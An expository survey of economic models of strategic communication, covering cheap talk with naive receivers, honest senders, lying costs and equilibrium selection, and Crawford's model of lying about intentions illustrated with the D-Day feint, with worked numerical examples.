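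The belief about the upper gap is stronger than necessary. A strategic receiver could keep subtracting 2, spending 7.8 after "9.8", and the adviser would still have no reason to send that message.

The belief about low claims is harder to defend. As with a constant overstatement when there is a lowest state, a strategic receiver has to take an unusually modest request as a sign of a fairly high budget. Here he must respond to "1" by spending at least 3. Otherwise, the adviser would claim 1 in some low states.

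Kartik's equilibrium does not depend on this belief, because it uses the rising overstatement described earlier for a state with a lower bound. With the same numbers, the lowest claim is "1". The adviser already overstates by almost 2 when the right budget is 3, so the cut near the top is still 7.6 to one decimal place. A strategic receiver can take any claim below "1" to mean the state is 0. Kartik also restricts beliefs after unused messages, using a condition adapted from earlier work on signalling, and this leaves only equilibria of this form. Ottaviani and Squintani prove that their equilibrium exists but not that it is unique, and partition equilibria can also exist when few receivers are naive.

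The finding that some claims in the middle of the scale go unused may also depend on the assumption that all senders in the same state are alike. In Bertomeu's model, senders differ in the private standards they try to keep to. Two analysts who agree about a company then prefer different reports, and senders collectively use every report between the lowest and the highest. Senders can still bunch at the top of the scale, because some want to go higher than it allows.

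### How small the bias must be

The existence result, Proposition 1, requires b/U to be below a threshold that depends on α. With a limit of 10, the bias must be less than about 2.78 when α = 1/2 and less than 1.25 when α = 1/4. For naive shares below 1/4 Ottaviani and Squintani do not calculate the threshold, but they prove that a small enough bias always satisfies it. (Kartik describes their restriction as requiring a large conflict of interest, which is the wrong way round.)

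The threshold comes from the same beliefs about low claims. Suppose α = 1/2 and b = 3. The formula then gives a threshold of 2.8. In that state, the adviser wants spending of 5.8, and her expected loss in equilibrium is 9. The lowest claim in use is "6". If she instead says "5.8", a naive receiver spends 5.8, while a strategic one concludes that the state is 10 and spends 10. This lowers her expected loss to 8.82, so she deviates, even though the same belief deters her in low states.

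Communication can still be possible with a larger bias. Kartik shows that an equilibrium with his structure exists for any bias, although the range of revealed states may be empty. For b = 3 and α = 1/2, the adviser still reveals states below about 3.1. Once b reaches 10, she wants even a naive receiver to choose the maximum in every state, so she always says "10" and strategic receivers learn nothing.

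Ottaviani and Squintani acknowledge that naive receivers who reject impossible claims are already somewhat sophisticated. The receiver in the example knows that no budget can exceed 10, yet he believes "10" every time he hears it, although the adviser says it in almost a quarter of cases and the right amount is nearly always lower. This may describe someone who takes advice once or twice in his life, such as a first-time investor, but it is less convincing for someone who hears from the same adviser every year and can compare her claims with what happened.

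### Doubt about the sender's motives

Informative low reports and uninformative high ones can also arise when every receiver is strategic. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) models investors who do not know whether a financial analyst shares their interests or wants to push the share price up. This uncertainty rules out full revelation. Analysts whose interests match the investors' can never credibly report good news, but under certain conditions they can still credibly report bad news.

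In the budget example, suppose the adviser is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 6, and only she knows which. In one equilibrium, the biased adviser says "high" in every state. The unbiased adviser names the exact budget when it is below 5.86 and says "high" otherwise. The decision maker believes an exact figure because only the unbiased adviser sends one. When he hears "high", he spends 5.86, the average right budget across all the cases in which he hears that message.

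Neither adviser can do better by sending a different message. The biased one wants spending of at least 6 in every state, so she sends the message that leads to the most spending. The unbiased one wants spending of 9 when the right budget is 9, but no message leads to more than 5.86. If one did, the biased adviser would send it too, and the decision maker would stop trusting it.

The decision maker spends 5 on average, which is the average right budget. He overspends when a biased adviser reports "high" in a low state and underspends when an unbiased adviser reports "high" in a state such as 9, and these errors cancel. The errors don't cancel when receivers are naive. In the earlier example, naive receivers never underspend, and they overspend by 1.81 on average. A crowded top category is therefore not enough to show that anyone is being fooled.

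Receivers' responses to low reports distinguish the two explanations better. In the Morgan–Stocken example, a strategic receiver takes a low report at face value and is suspicious only of "high". When the sender's bias is known and some receivers are naive, a strategic receiver discounts low reports too. Blanes i Vidal (2003) similarly predicts, from a model of a possibly biased analyst, that investors react more strongly to bad news than to good news, and that the difference grows with their suspicion of the analyst. Data on earnings forecasts supported both predictions.

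## Which equilibrium survives when naivety or the cost of lying is very small?

When naive receivers are rare, an adviser with a bias of 1 has almost no room to exaggerate on a scale that stops at 10. The game is then close to pure cheap talk, which has more than one equilibrium. In the running example, the adviser either babbles, which leads to spending of 5, or reports whether the right budget is below or above 3, which leads to spending of 1.5 or 6.5. Several economists have asked whether a small amount of naivety or honesty rules out one of these equilibria.

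*Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) explains why the usual ways of choosing between equilibria don't settle the question. Both players prefer the two-interval equilibrium before the adviser learns the state. But an adviser who has learned that the right budget is 4 wants spending of 5, which is exactly what babbling gives her. Standard refinements, which restrict what the receiver may believe after an unused message, have no effect here because a babbling adviser can pick her words at random and leave no message unused.

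Joseph Farrell's 1993 proposal rules out too much. He assumes that the adviser can always make a new statement, and that the decision maker believes it if exactly the advisers it describes would gain from being believed. In the two-interval equilibrium, an adviser could announce that the right budget is above 6.33. A decision maker who believed her would spend 8.17, which advisers prefer to their equilibrium outcome exactly when the right budget is above 6.33, so this equilibrium fails. Babbling fails in the same way, because an adviser could announce that the right budget is below 2, so no equilibrium is left.

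### A test in the lowest state

Chen, Kartik and Sobel propose a weaker condition, "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium satisfies this condition if the sender in the lowest state does at least as well as she would if the receiver knew the state.

In state 0 the adviser wants spending of 1. If the decision maker knew the state, he would spend 0, which is 1 away from her ideal. Babbling leads to spending of 5, which is 4 away, so it fails the test. The two-interval equilibrium leads to spending of 1.5, which is only 0.5 away, so it passes.

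With uniform states and squared losses, the condition requires the lowest interval's width, w, to be at most 4b. The receiver spends w/2 when he hears that the state is in that interval, and the sender in state 0 prefers this to spending of 0 as long as w/2 is at most 2b. If the lowest interval is wider than 4b, there is room for another interval. N intervals cover a range of Nw + 2bN(N − 1), and when w exceeds 4b this is more than 2bN(N + 1), which is the room that N + 1 intervals need. Therefore, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes. Chen and colleagues prove the same for other preferences and distributions that satisfy the Crawford–Sobel regularity condition. Without the regularity condition, several equilibria may pass, but at least one always does.

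A sender with an upward bias sometimes wants the receiver to know that the state is low. If he cannot tell it from much higher states, he spends more than even she wants. Suppose the adviser could prove that the right budget is no higher than its true level, for instance by showing a contractor's binding offer. Chen and colleagues show that allowing such proof eliminates every equilibrium that fails their condition and keeps the others.

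### A few honest senders and a few naive receivers

The condition would be more convincing if it followed from how people behave. *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers* (Chen, 2011) adds two kinds of non-strategic player to the Crawford–Sobel model. With a small probability θ, the sender is honest and always reports the true state. Independently, the receiver is naive with probability α. Otherwise, each player is strategic and knows these probabilities, but not which kind of opponent they face.

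Honest advisers report the true state, so every message is sent in some state. A strategic decision maker can therefore always interpret a claim, and he believes any claim that only honest advisers make. As a result, babbling is no longer an equilibrium. If strategic advisers said "10" in every state, only an honest adviser would say "1", and the decision maker would spend 1 on hearing it. A strategic adviser in state 0, who wants him to spend exactly 1, would then say "1" instead of "10".

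Chen studies message-monotone equilibria, in which the strategic sender doesn't randomise and never makes a lower claim in a higher state. In these equilibria, strategic senders exaggerate, and many of them send the same messages. Strategic receivers are sceptical. When a claim could come from an honest sender or from a strategic one in a lower state, they choose an action between the two states.

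Chen finds that a strategic receiver may respond to a stronger claim with a more moderate action. Suppose that a quarter of receivers are naive and that only honest advisers make claims up to "0.5". A strategic adviser in state 0 can then get spending of 0.5 from either kind of receiver by saying "0.5". She wants 1, so she is tempted to say "0.6", which would get 0.6 from a naive receiver. To remove the temptation, a strategic receiver must spend at most about 0.47 after "0.6", compared with 0.5 after "0.5". This is a reasonable response if strategic advisers in states close to 0 are among those who say "0.6". Once claims are high enough for naive receivers to spend more than the adviser wants, exaggerating more moves their spending further from what she wants, and the strategic response can rise with the claim again.

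As θ and α approach zero, the equilibrium approaches a Crawford–Sobel equilibrium with the most intervals, and strategic senders use only the top messages. If claims come in steps of 0.1, the adviser in the limit says "9.9" when the right budget is below 3 and "10" when it is above. A strategic decision maker who hears "9.9" spends about 1.5. Chen and colleagues show that any limit of message-monotone equilibria satisfies their condition on the lowest state under more general preferences too.

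When states have no upper limit, by contrast, even a tiny naive share allows full revelation, because the sender can always make a higher claim. On a scale that stops at 10, she soon reaches the top. With one naive receiver in a hundred and no honest senders, her claim would rise from "1" to "10" before the right budget reached 0.4, given the rising overstatement derived earlier.

### A small cost of lying

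Kartik reaches a similar limit without any naive receivers. In his model the sender bears a cost that is lowest when she tells the truth, and each further step away from the truth costs more than the last. The cost may be a penalty after an audit, the effort of falsifying accounts or a plain dislike of lying, which many people show in experiments. A number k measures its intensity. In the quadratic version, the sender's payoff is

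−(y − x − b)² − k(m − x)².

Suppose she overstates by the same amount in every state. The receiver subtracts that amount, so raising the claim by a little raises his action by just as much. At the true state his action is b below her ideal, so the marginal gain is 2b. The marginal cost is 2k(m − x). The two are equal when

m = x + b/k.

If there is a lowest state, the sender tells the truth there, and her overstatement rises towards b/k in higher states. If there is also a highest state, she cannot reveal every state, however large k is. In Kartik's equilibria, as in those with naive receivers, she then reveals low states and makes the highest claim in high states. If the high states are divided into several intervals, she phrases that claim differently in each.

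In the running example with k = 1/2, the overstatement approaches 2. The adviser says "0" in state 0 and about "7.96" in state 6. In states from 7.58 upwards she says "10", and the decision maker responds by spending 8.79. Strategic receivers learned almost the same when half of receivers were naive, with the cut at 7.6 and a response to "10" of 8.8. But naive receivers in the earlier example overspent by 1.81 on average. With lying costs, every receiver allows for the exaggeration, and average spending equals the average right budget.

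The adviser incurs a loss for exaggerating even though she doesn't fool the decision maker. In state 6, she loses 1 because he chooses 6 instead of 7, and another 1.93 for lying. If he could see the state, she would tell the truth and lose only 1. But if she says "6" when he expects exaggeration, he concludes that the right budget is about 4.1, and her loss rises from 2.93 to 8.4.

The two models are nevertheless closely related. With one receiver who may be naive, the sender's expected payoff is

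−(1 − α)(y − x − b)² − α(m − x − b)²,

where y is the strategic receiver's action. Dividing by 1 − α and writing k for α/(1 − α) gives

−(y − x − b)² − k(m − x − b)².

This is the payoff with lying costs, except that the message that minimises the cost term is now x + b instead of x, as long as x + b is within the scale. The sender overstates by b because she wants naive receivers to overspend by that amount. Signalling to strategic receivers adds at most b/k, and b + b/k equals b/α, as in the formula m = x + b/α. With α = 1/4 and b = 1, for example, k is 1/3, and the overstatement of 4 consists of 1 to influence naive receivers and 3 for signalling.

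The sender reveals a smaller range of states as lying costs fall. For small enough k there is generally an equilibrium in which she reveals no state exactly and divides the states into intervals, as in the Crawford–Sobel model. In the example, this equilibrium exists when k is at most 0.0075. The adviser claims "10" in every state, but phrases the claim one way when the state is below 3 and another way when it is above 3. In state 0, the claim leads the decision maker to spend 1.5, which gives the adviser a loss of 0.25 plus 100k for the cost of lying. If she told the truth, the decision maker would spend 0 and her loss would be 1. She therefore lies as long as 100k is at most 0.75.

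Babbling does not survive even a tiny lying cost, provided that the decision maker never spends less after a higher claim. Suppose that every adviser makes the same claim and the decision maker spends 5. If the claim is anything other than "0", an adviser in state 0 gains by saying "0", because she avoids the cost of lying and spending will be between 0 and 5, which she likes at least as well as 5. If the claim is "0", an adviser in state 10 gains by saying "10", because she avoids the cost and spending will be at least 5, which she also likes at least as well as 5. Chen and colleagues extend this reasoning to show that as k approaches zero, equilibria in which claims rise with the state and actions rise with the claim can approach only outcomes that satisfy their condition.

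### Babbling in front of naive receivers

Naive receivers alone do not have this effect. Babbling is one of the partition outcomes that survive when a small share of receivers is naive (Ottaviani and Squintani, Proposition 2).

Suppose the adviser says "5" in every state. A naive decision maker then spends 5, and so does a strategic one. In state 0 she would like to say "1", because a naive receiver would respond with exactly the spending she wants. The equilibrium deters her through the strategic receiver, who responds to any unused claim m by spending

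(5 − αm)/(1 − α).

Expected spending is then 5 after every claim. With α = 1/10, a strategic receiver spends 5.44 after "1" and 4.44 after "10". In every state, claiming something other than "5" would therefore only add risk. In this example, the required responses stay between 0 and 10 for any naive share up to one half, so babbling can survive even when naive receivers are common. The two-interval outcome survives over the same range.

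Naive receivers limit the sender to one message per interval in these equilibria, because if two messages led to the same response from strategic receivers, she would choose between them by their effect on naive receivers.

These equilibria need the odd beliefs mentioned earlier. Here, a strategic receiver must take a request for 1 million as evidence that the right budget is above 5 million. Nothing in the model contradicts this belief, because nobody makes such requests. A few honest advisers would change that by requesting 1 million when that is the right budget. Kartik points out that in Chen's model, honest advisers replace assumptions about what receivers believe after unused messages.

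A little laboratory evidence suggests that such beliefs matter. *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2014) studied games in which two senders advise one receiver. Subjects were more likely to play equilibria that were robust in theory than equilibria that required implausible beliefs. The games differ from the one discussed here, but the result gives some reason to doubt that people would sustain a babbling equilibrium by reading requests backwards.

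### How much depends on ordered claims

Honest senders are not enough for the selection result, which also requires that strategic senders never make lower claims in higher states. Chen and colleagues note that without this requirement, in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, every equilibrium of the original game is a limit of equilibria with a few honest and naive players. They do not know whether dropping the requirement would let other outcomes survive in the model with lying costs.

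Ordered claims can select an equilibrium even when nobody is honest or naive and lying is free. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Gordon, Kartik and colleagues, 2022) requires both players to respect the order of the messages, including those that are almost never sent. Suppose there are three messages and the adviser sends the middle one in every state. The decision maker must then take the lowest message as a sign of state 0 and the highest as a sign of state 10. An adviser in state 0 prefers spending of 0 to spending of 5, so she switches to the lowest message. The paper then repeatedly discards strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Under the regularity condition, only the outcome with the most intervals survives, and it again uses only the highest messages. The order alone does not rule out babbling, which remains an equilibrium if the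 decision maker may respond to all three messages in the same way.

The case for the two-interval equilibrium is therefore fairly strong when claims have an obvious order, as amounts and grades do, and at least some senders are honest or reluctant to lie. It is hard to see how babbling could last under these conditions. The case is much weaker when messages have no natural order, and having a few naive receivers is not enough on its own to support the two-interval equilibrium.

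The kind of imperfection also matters, since some small departures from the standard model can destroy communication. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, studies senders whose preferences do not depend on the state. Earlier research had found equilibria in which such senders can persuade a receiver who knows exactly what they want. When Barton adds small random differences in preferences that only the sender observes, persuasion is generally impossible, though it can survive if the sender's preferences depend slightly on the state. The adviser's ideal budget does depend on the state, so this result does not overturn the selection of the two-interval equilibrium.

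Even where the selection argument works, the decision maker learns only whether the right budget is below or above 3, and his expected squared error is still about 3.08. With k = 1/2, the error falls to about 0.12. Communication improves much on the standard prediction only when the departure from the standard model is substantial.

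## How does Crawford's earlier model of lying about intentions fit in?

The adviser and the decision maker in the budget example share some interests, but enemies don't. Cheap talk between enemies conveys nothing if both are strategic, yet in practice enemies do fool each other about what they are going to do. Crawford modeled such lies in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, which he presented in lecture slides in 2001 and published in full in the *American Economic Review* in 2003. Kartik and colleagues, whose own model came out four years later, credit Crawford with the first analysis of how bounded rationality affects the outcome of communication.

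### The puzzle of D-Day

In 1944 the Allies could invade France at Calais or in Normandy. They chose Normandy and tried to make the Germans expect Calais. Hendricks and McAfee (2006), in *Feints*, describe this deception, code-named Operation Fortitude. The Allies invented an army group under General George Patton, with plywood aircraft, inflatable tanks and rubber landing craft, and sent coded radio traffic for the Germans to intercept. Even after the landings began, they dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy. The German high command thought the Normandy landings were a diversion and kept 19 divisions at Calais.

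Crawford uses a simplified version of this story as his main example, and admits the real history was much more complex. Calais was easier to attack, so the Allies would have gained more from finding it undefended than from finding Normandy undefended. In his 2019 lecture, Crawford asks why the Germans let an easily faked message from an enemy influence them. He also asks why the Allies, if they expected the trick to work, didn't feint at Normandy and land at Calais.

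### Explanations in which everyone is rational

A rational receiver may believe a liar if he isn't sure that she is his enemy. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models a sender who deals repeatedly with a receiver who doesn't know her motives. She becomes credible by giving him accurate and valuable information. A friend always tells the truth, and an enemy does too until she can gain enough from a lie to give up her reputation for it.

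Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extend this model to senders whose own information may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be honest or a liar. An honest forecaster is right 80 per cent of the time, and a liar is equally well informed but always announces the opposite of what she believes. After one wrong forecast, the probability that the forecaster is honest falls from 50 to 20 per cent. With perfect information it would fall to zero, because an honest forecaster would never be wrong. Since honest forecasters also make mistakes, investors can never be certain that a forecaster is lying, so a liar can manipulate prices repeatedly.

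Reputation of this kind cannot explain D-Day, because the Germans knew the Allies were their enemies. Hendricks and McAfee offer a model of deception between declared enemies, in which an attacker divides her force between two places. The defender sees only a noisy signal of which place is getting more, and then divides his own force. To mislead him, she has to send real forces to the wrong place.

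The size of the feint depends on how revealing the signal is. Suppose only one of the two battles matters, and the attacker's payoff is the share of her force she sends there minus the share the defender sends of his. If the signal is very noisy, even a tiny diversion keeps the defender unsure which battle is the real target. The attacker then sends almost her whole force to the target, the defender splits his equally, and her payoff is about 1/2.

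If the signal is very revealing, it almost always points to the place with more than half of the attacker's force, so a feint must use about half of it. She randomises between feinting and attacking with everything. The defender sends three quarters of his force where the signal points. An all-out attack then gives her 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, and a feint gives her about 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, so she is willing to do either.

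Hendricks and McAfee treat Normandy as a case with a noisy signal, which fits how little the fake army cost compared with the real one but fits the German response less well. With a noisy signal, the defender should divide his forces almost equally, favoring the place the signal indicates only slightly. The Germans, however, were firmly convinced that the main attack would come at Calais.

Crawford's main objection is that Hendricks and McAfee's model does not explain why the feint was at Calais and the attack in Normandy, rather than the reverse. The attacker in the model picks her target at random. In an earlier version, Hendricks and McAfee allowed for Calais being the easier target and found that this made no qualitative difference. Crawford adds that faking an army is closer to cheap talk than to a costly division of forces, and he doubts that players in a one-time situation would settle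 on such a delicate balance of random choices.

### Crawford's game

In Crawford's game, the sender attacks Calais or Normandy, and the receiver defends one of them. They choose at the same time, but first she sends a message, "Calais" or "Normandy", about where she will attack. The message does not bind her or directly affect her payoff. The table gives her payoff followed by his, where a is greater than 1.

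| | Receiver defends Normandy (L) | Receiver defends Calais (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Sender attacks Calais (U) | a, −a | 0, 0 |
| Sender attacks Normandy (D) | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

Suppose a = 1.4 and both players are strategic. The message then conveys no information, and both players randomise. The sender attacks Calais with probability 1/(1 + a), or about 0.417, and the receiver defends Normandy with the same probability. Attacking Calais wins 1.4 with probability 0.417, and attacking Normandy wins 1 with probability 0.583. Either way, the sender's expected payoff is 0.583 and the receiver's is −0.583.

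This equilibrium partly explains the choice of target. The sender wins at Normandy 34 per cent of the time and at Calais only 17 per cent of the time, because the receiver guards Calais, the more valuable target, more heavily. But the equilibrium gives the sender no reason to build a fake army, since the receiver would ignore it.

### Mortal and Sophisticated players

Crawford therefore assumes that some senders and some receivers are not fully strategic. He calls them Mortals and the fully strategic players Sophisticated. Mortals start by assuming that people tell the truth or believe what they hear, then reason a few steps from there. This is an early form of what economists now call level-k thinking.

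Mortal receivers are either believers or inverters. Believers, who correspond to the naive receivers of the budget example, defend the place the sender names. Inverters assume she is lying and defend the other place.

Mortal senders are Liars or Truthtellers, and both attack Calais. A Liar says "Normandy" because she expects the receiver to believe her and leave Calais undefended. Some Truthtellers are simply honest. Others say "Calais" as a double bluff, expecting the receiver to assume they are lying. Liars and double-bluffers attack Calais because it is the larger prize and they are sure of fooling the receiver.

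Sophisticated players know how common each type is, but they can't tell which type they are facing. Since Mortals follow fixed rules, Crawford can treat their behaviour as given and analyse only the choices of the Sophisticated players, in what he calls the reduced game.

The reduced game is not zero-sum, even though each encounter is. A Sophisticated sender's expected payoff includes what she wins from Believers and Inverters, which Sophisticated receivers do not lose. Similarly, a Sophisticated receiver's expected payoff depends partly on what Mortal senders do.

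The messages are no longer cheap talk either, because Believers and Inverters respond to the words themselves, as naive receivers do in the budget example. A Sophisticated receiver can also infer something about the sender's type from the message, which matters to him because Mortal senders are predictable.

### The feint worked through

Suppose again that a = 1.4. Forty-five per cent of the receivers are Believers, 15 per cent are Inverters and 40 per cent are Sophisticated. Sixty per cent of the senders are Liars, 20 per cent are Truthtellers and 20 per cent are Sophisticated.

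In equilibrium, Sophisticated receivers defend Calais after either message. A Sophisticated sender who expects this has four options.

| Message | Attack | Receivers she beats | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Calais" | Normandy | Believers, Sophisticated | 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 |
| "Normandy" | Calais | Believers | 1.4 × 0.45 = 0.63 |
| "Normandy" | Normandy | Inverters, Sophisticated | 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55 |
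| "Calais" | Calais | Inverters | 1.4 × 0.15 = 0.21 |

The sender's best option is the one the Allies chose, which is to say "Calais" and attack Normandy. Saying "Normandy" and attacking Calais would win a larger prize, but only against Believers, because Sophisticated receivers are already defending Calais.

For this to be an equilibrium, Sophisticated receivers must be right to defend Calais after either message. The message "Normandy" comes only from Liars, who attack Calais, so defending Calais is the best response. The message "Calais" comes equally often from Truthtellers, who attack Calais, and from Sophisticated senders, who attack Normandy. If a Sophisticated receiver defends Calais after this message, he loses 1 when the attack is on Normandy, for an expected loss of 0.5. If he defends Normandy, he loses 1.4 when the attack is on Calais, for an expected loss of 0.7, so he defends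 Calais.

Whether the sender has fooled a Sophisticated receiver depends partly on what "fooled" means. Hendricks and McAfee describe Crawford's result as a rational sender sometimes fooling a rational receiver, while Crawford writes in the abstract of *Lying for Strategic Advantage* that rational players "are not themselves fooled". A Sophisticated receiver who hears "Calais" knows there is a one-half chance of an attack there, so his beliefs are correct even when his choice turns out badly. By the definition Sobel later gave, the message does not deceive him, because "Normandy" would have made him certain that she would attack Calais, which is further from the truth.

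The message also matters less to the outcome than the story of the fake army suggests. If the sender attacked Normandy and said so, she would still get 0.55, because Sophisticated receivers would defend Calais anyway. They do so mainly because four in five senders are Mortals who attack it. Lying adds 0.30, the share of Believers minus the share of Inverters.

The expected payoffs of all six types follow from the same shares.

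| Type | Share of senders or receivers | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated sender | 20% | 0.85 |
| Liar | 60% | 0.63 |
| Truthteller | 20% | 0.21 |
| Sophisticated receiver | 40% | −0.20 |
| Inverter | 15% | −0.28 |
| Believer | 45% | −1.04 |

When everyone was strategic, senders expected to win 0.583 and receivers expected to lose the same amount. The average across types is now almost the same, at 0.59, but Believers bear most of the losses. Inverters do surprisingly well because most senders are Liars, and the right response to a Liar is to assume the message is false.

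### When the feint works

Crawford's main result, Proposition 1, describes the sequential equilibria (close relatives of perfect Bayesian equilibria) for all combinations of shares, apart from borderline cases. When Sophisticated players are rare enough in both roles, there is one equilibrium, and nobody randomises. A Sophisticated sender chooses the message that fools the more common kind of Mortal receiver, and a Sophisticated receiver defends Calais whatever he hears. When Sophisticated players are common in both roles, they randomise, and every type has the same expected payoff as in the game without Mortals. Between these cases there are equilibria in which a Sophisticated sender varies her message.

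In the equilibrium without randomising, Sophisticated receivers defend Calais. To see why, suppose a Sophisticated sender regularly said "Calais" and attacked Normandy, and Sophisticated receivers responded to "Calais" by defending Normandy. Her attack would beat only Believers, winning her 1 from each. She could win 1.4 from each Believer by saying "Normandy" and attacking Calais, so she would not keep to her plan.

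Her choice of target depends on how many receivers are Believers. When they outnumber Inverters, attacking Calais wins a from each Believer. Attacking Normandy wins only 1, but from everyone except the Inverters. She therefore prefers Normandy if

a × (share of Believers) + (share of Inverters) < 1.

In the example, the left side is 0.63 + 0.15 = 0.78. If 15 per cent of receivers are Inverters, she would switch to saying "Normandy" and attacking Calais only if Believers made up more than 61 per cent.

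In his 2019 lecture, Crawford goes further and states that no sensible equilibrium has Sophisticated senders trying for the more valuable win. But the conditions in his earlier model allow such an equilibrium when Believers are common enough. If 70 per cent of receivers were Believers and 15 per cent Inverters, the expected payoff would be 0.98 from attacking Calais and 0.85 from attacking Normandy. Even then, Sophisticated receivers would defend Calais and lose nothing.

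The feint also requires enough senders who mean what they say. A Sophisticated receiver defends Calais after hearing "Calais" only if the share of Sophisticated senders is less than *a* times the share of Truthtellers. In the example, the share of Sophisticated senders is 20 per cent, which is below the limit of 28 per cent.

Suppose instead that 40 per cent of senders are Sophisticated, 45 per cent are Liars and 15 per cent are Truthtellers. If every Sophisticated sender feinted, 73 per cent of "Calais" messages would come before an attack on Normandy, and Sophisticated receivers would defend Normandy. In equilibrium, a Sophisticated sender therefore feints only about half the time and otherwise behaves like a Liar. Sophisticated receivers who hear "Calais" defend Calais 45 per cent of the time. The Sophisticated sender's expected payoff falls to 0.63, the same as a Liar's.

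In the original example, Believers are three times as common as Inverters, and Liars three times as common as Truthtellers. Keeping those ratios, Crawford calculates that the D-Day pattern arises whenever fewer than 58 per cent of receivers are Believers and fewer than 26 per cent of senders are Sophisticated. He considers these ranges plausible, but nobody knows the shares among wartime commanders. The calculation therefore shows only that the model can produce what happened on D-Day.

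When Inverters outnumber Believers, a sender can fool more receivers by telling the truth than by lying. Crawford's 2019 lecture gives an example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming waits on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao thinks the fires are a trick, takes that road and runs into the ambush. Both generals would have preferred the main road, so Kongming, like the Allies, won at the less valuable place.

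The same thing happens in the numerical example if Inverters swap shares with Believers, and Liars with Truthtellers. A Sophisticated sender says "Normandy", attacks Normandy and again expects 0.85. A message's usefulness to her depends on which Mortals it misleads, so a true message can be as useful as a false one.

This account of D-Day demands less of the Sophisticated players than one based on random choices. Crawford shows that in equilibria without randomising, they can find their strategies by ruling out inferior ones in at most three rounds. They need to know the payoffs and roughly how common each type is, which they could learn from other conflicts that are only loosely similar.

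### How many Sophisticated players protect the rest

Suppose now that 80 per cent of senders are Sophisticated, 15 per cent are Liars and 5 per cent are Truthtellers. Of the receivers, 60 per cent are Sophisticated, 30 per cent are Believers and 10 per cent are Inverters. Sophisticated players adjust their random choices to offset what Mortals do.

When the sender says "Normandy", Believers defend Normandy. If Sophisticated receivers do the same 19 per cent of the time, Normandy is defended with overall probability 0.417, as in the game without Mortals. When the sender says "Calais", Inverters are the only Mortals who defend Normandy, so Sophisticated receivers must defend it 53 per cent of the time to keep the probability at 0.417. The sender's expected payoff is then 0.583 wherever she attacks and whatever she says, so a Liar does as well as a Sophisticated sender.

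Sophisticated senders protect Mortal receivers in a similar way. All Mortal senders attack Calais, so Sophisticated senders attack it less often than they otherwise would. For example, they could say "Calais" a quarter of the time and attack Calais 27 per cent of the time after either message. The chance of an attack on Calais is then 0.417 whichever message a receiver hears. A Believer, who believes every message, loses 0.583 on average, the same as a Sophisticated receiver.

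This protection is a side effect of competition between Sophisticated players. If senders attacked Calais more often after one message than after another, Sophisticated receivers would exploit the pattern, and senders would have to change it.

The protection fails if there are too many Mortals. Every Mortal sender attacks Calais, so if they were more than 41.7 per cent of senders, Calais would be attacked too often whatever the other senders did. Likewise, if Believers were more than 41.7 per cent of receivers, Normandy would be defended too often after the message "Normandy", even if no Sophisticated receiver defended it.

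### Why both kinds might persist

Crawford conjectures that Mortals would not disappear entirely, even if they could learn to think strategically. While Sophisticated players are rare, they do better than Mortals, so their share grows. Once they are common enough to protect everyone, all types earn the same, and Mortals have no further reason to change. If sophistication has a cost, the population should settle in or near the range of shares where this happens.

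He bases the conjecture on an evolutionary model from Conlisk (2001), *Costly Predation and the Distribution of Competence*. In the model, people prey on one another, and greater competence costs more to acquire. In one example, "tricksters" and "suckers" coexist in the long run. Curiously, when a level of competence becomes more expensive, the share of people at that level does not change.

A population playing rock-paper-scissors illustrates this. Suppose the winner takes 1 from the loser, and playing rock costs an extra 0.3. In the mixed equilibrium, all three choices must earn the same after costs, so a third of the population plays rock, as before, while 43 per cent play scissors and 23 per cent play paper. Rock players make up for the extra cost by meeting more opponents they can beat.

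Conlisk's game is symmetric, while Crawford's has separate roles for sender and receiver, so Conlisk's game supports the conjecture only indirectly. Crawford did not derive the dynamics of his model, and they may not lead straight towards sophistication. In the worked example, a Sophisticated receiver loses 0.20 on average, an Inverter 0.28 and a Believer 1.04. If strategic thinking reduced a receiver's payoff by more than 0.08 per encounter, a Believer would do best to become an Inverter.

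### How it differs from the later models

Kartik and colleagues observe that their model and Crawford's both produce deception fairly directly, by adding players who don't follow equilibrium reasoning. In both cases, they are interested in how fully rational players respond. Ottaviani and Squintani distinguish Crawford's model from theirs by noting that his sender talks about her own plans, though the models also differ in several other ways.

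| | Crawford | Kartik and colleagues, Ottaviani and Squintani |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the message | What the sender is going to do | A fact that only the sender knows |
| Interests | Opposed | Partly shared |
| Who may be non-strategic | Senders and receivers | Receivers only |
| Misleading message | Whichever fools more Mortals, even a true one | An overstatement in the direction of the bias |
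| Effect of a very small non-strategic share | None on expected payoffs | Full revelation is possible if claims have no upper limit |
| What strategic receivers gain | They avoid most of the exploitation | They learn the state, at least in part of the range |

In the budget example, the right budget is fixed before the adviser speaks, and strategic receivers try to infer it from her message. In Crawford's game, the sender has yet to act when she sends her message, so a Sophisticated receiver uses it to infer what kind of sender he faces and, from that, what she is likely to do.

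In the D-Day example, this information doesn't help the receiver, because he would defend Calais whichever message he got, or if he got none. He loses less than he would in the standard game only because Mortal senders are predictable.

In the budget example, strategic receivers use what they learn to make better decisions, and the adviser can gain too. When the scale stops at 10 and half of receivers are naive, her expected loss is 1, compared with 4.08 when every receiver is strategic. A joint gain like this is impossible when interests are opposed.

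The D-Day result requires naive senders as well as naive receivers. Suppose every sender is Sophisticated, while the receivers are still 45 per cent Believers, 15 per cent Inverters and 40 per cent Sophisticated. In equilibrium, senders always say "Normandy" and attack Calais, the reverse of what the Allies did. They win 1.4 from each Believer and nothing from Inverters or Sophisticated receivers.

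The feint at Calais disappears because there are no Truthtellers left to give the receiver a reason to take "Calais" seriously. Honest senders have a similar role in Chen's model, where receivers take a low claim seriously because an honest adviser may have made it. Kartik and colleagues need no honest senders, because the prospect that naive receivers will overspend is enough to restrain their adviser.

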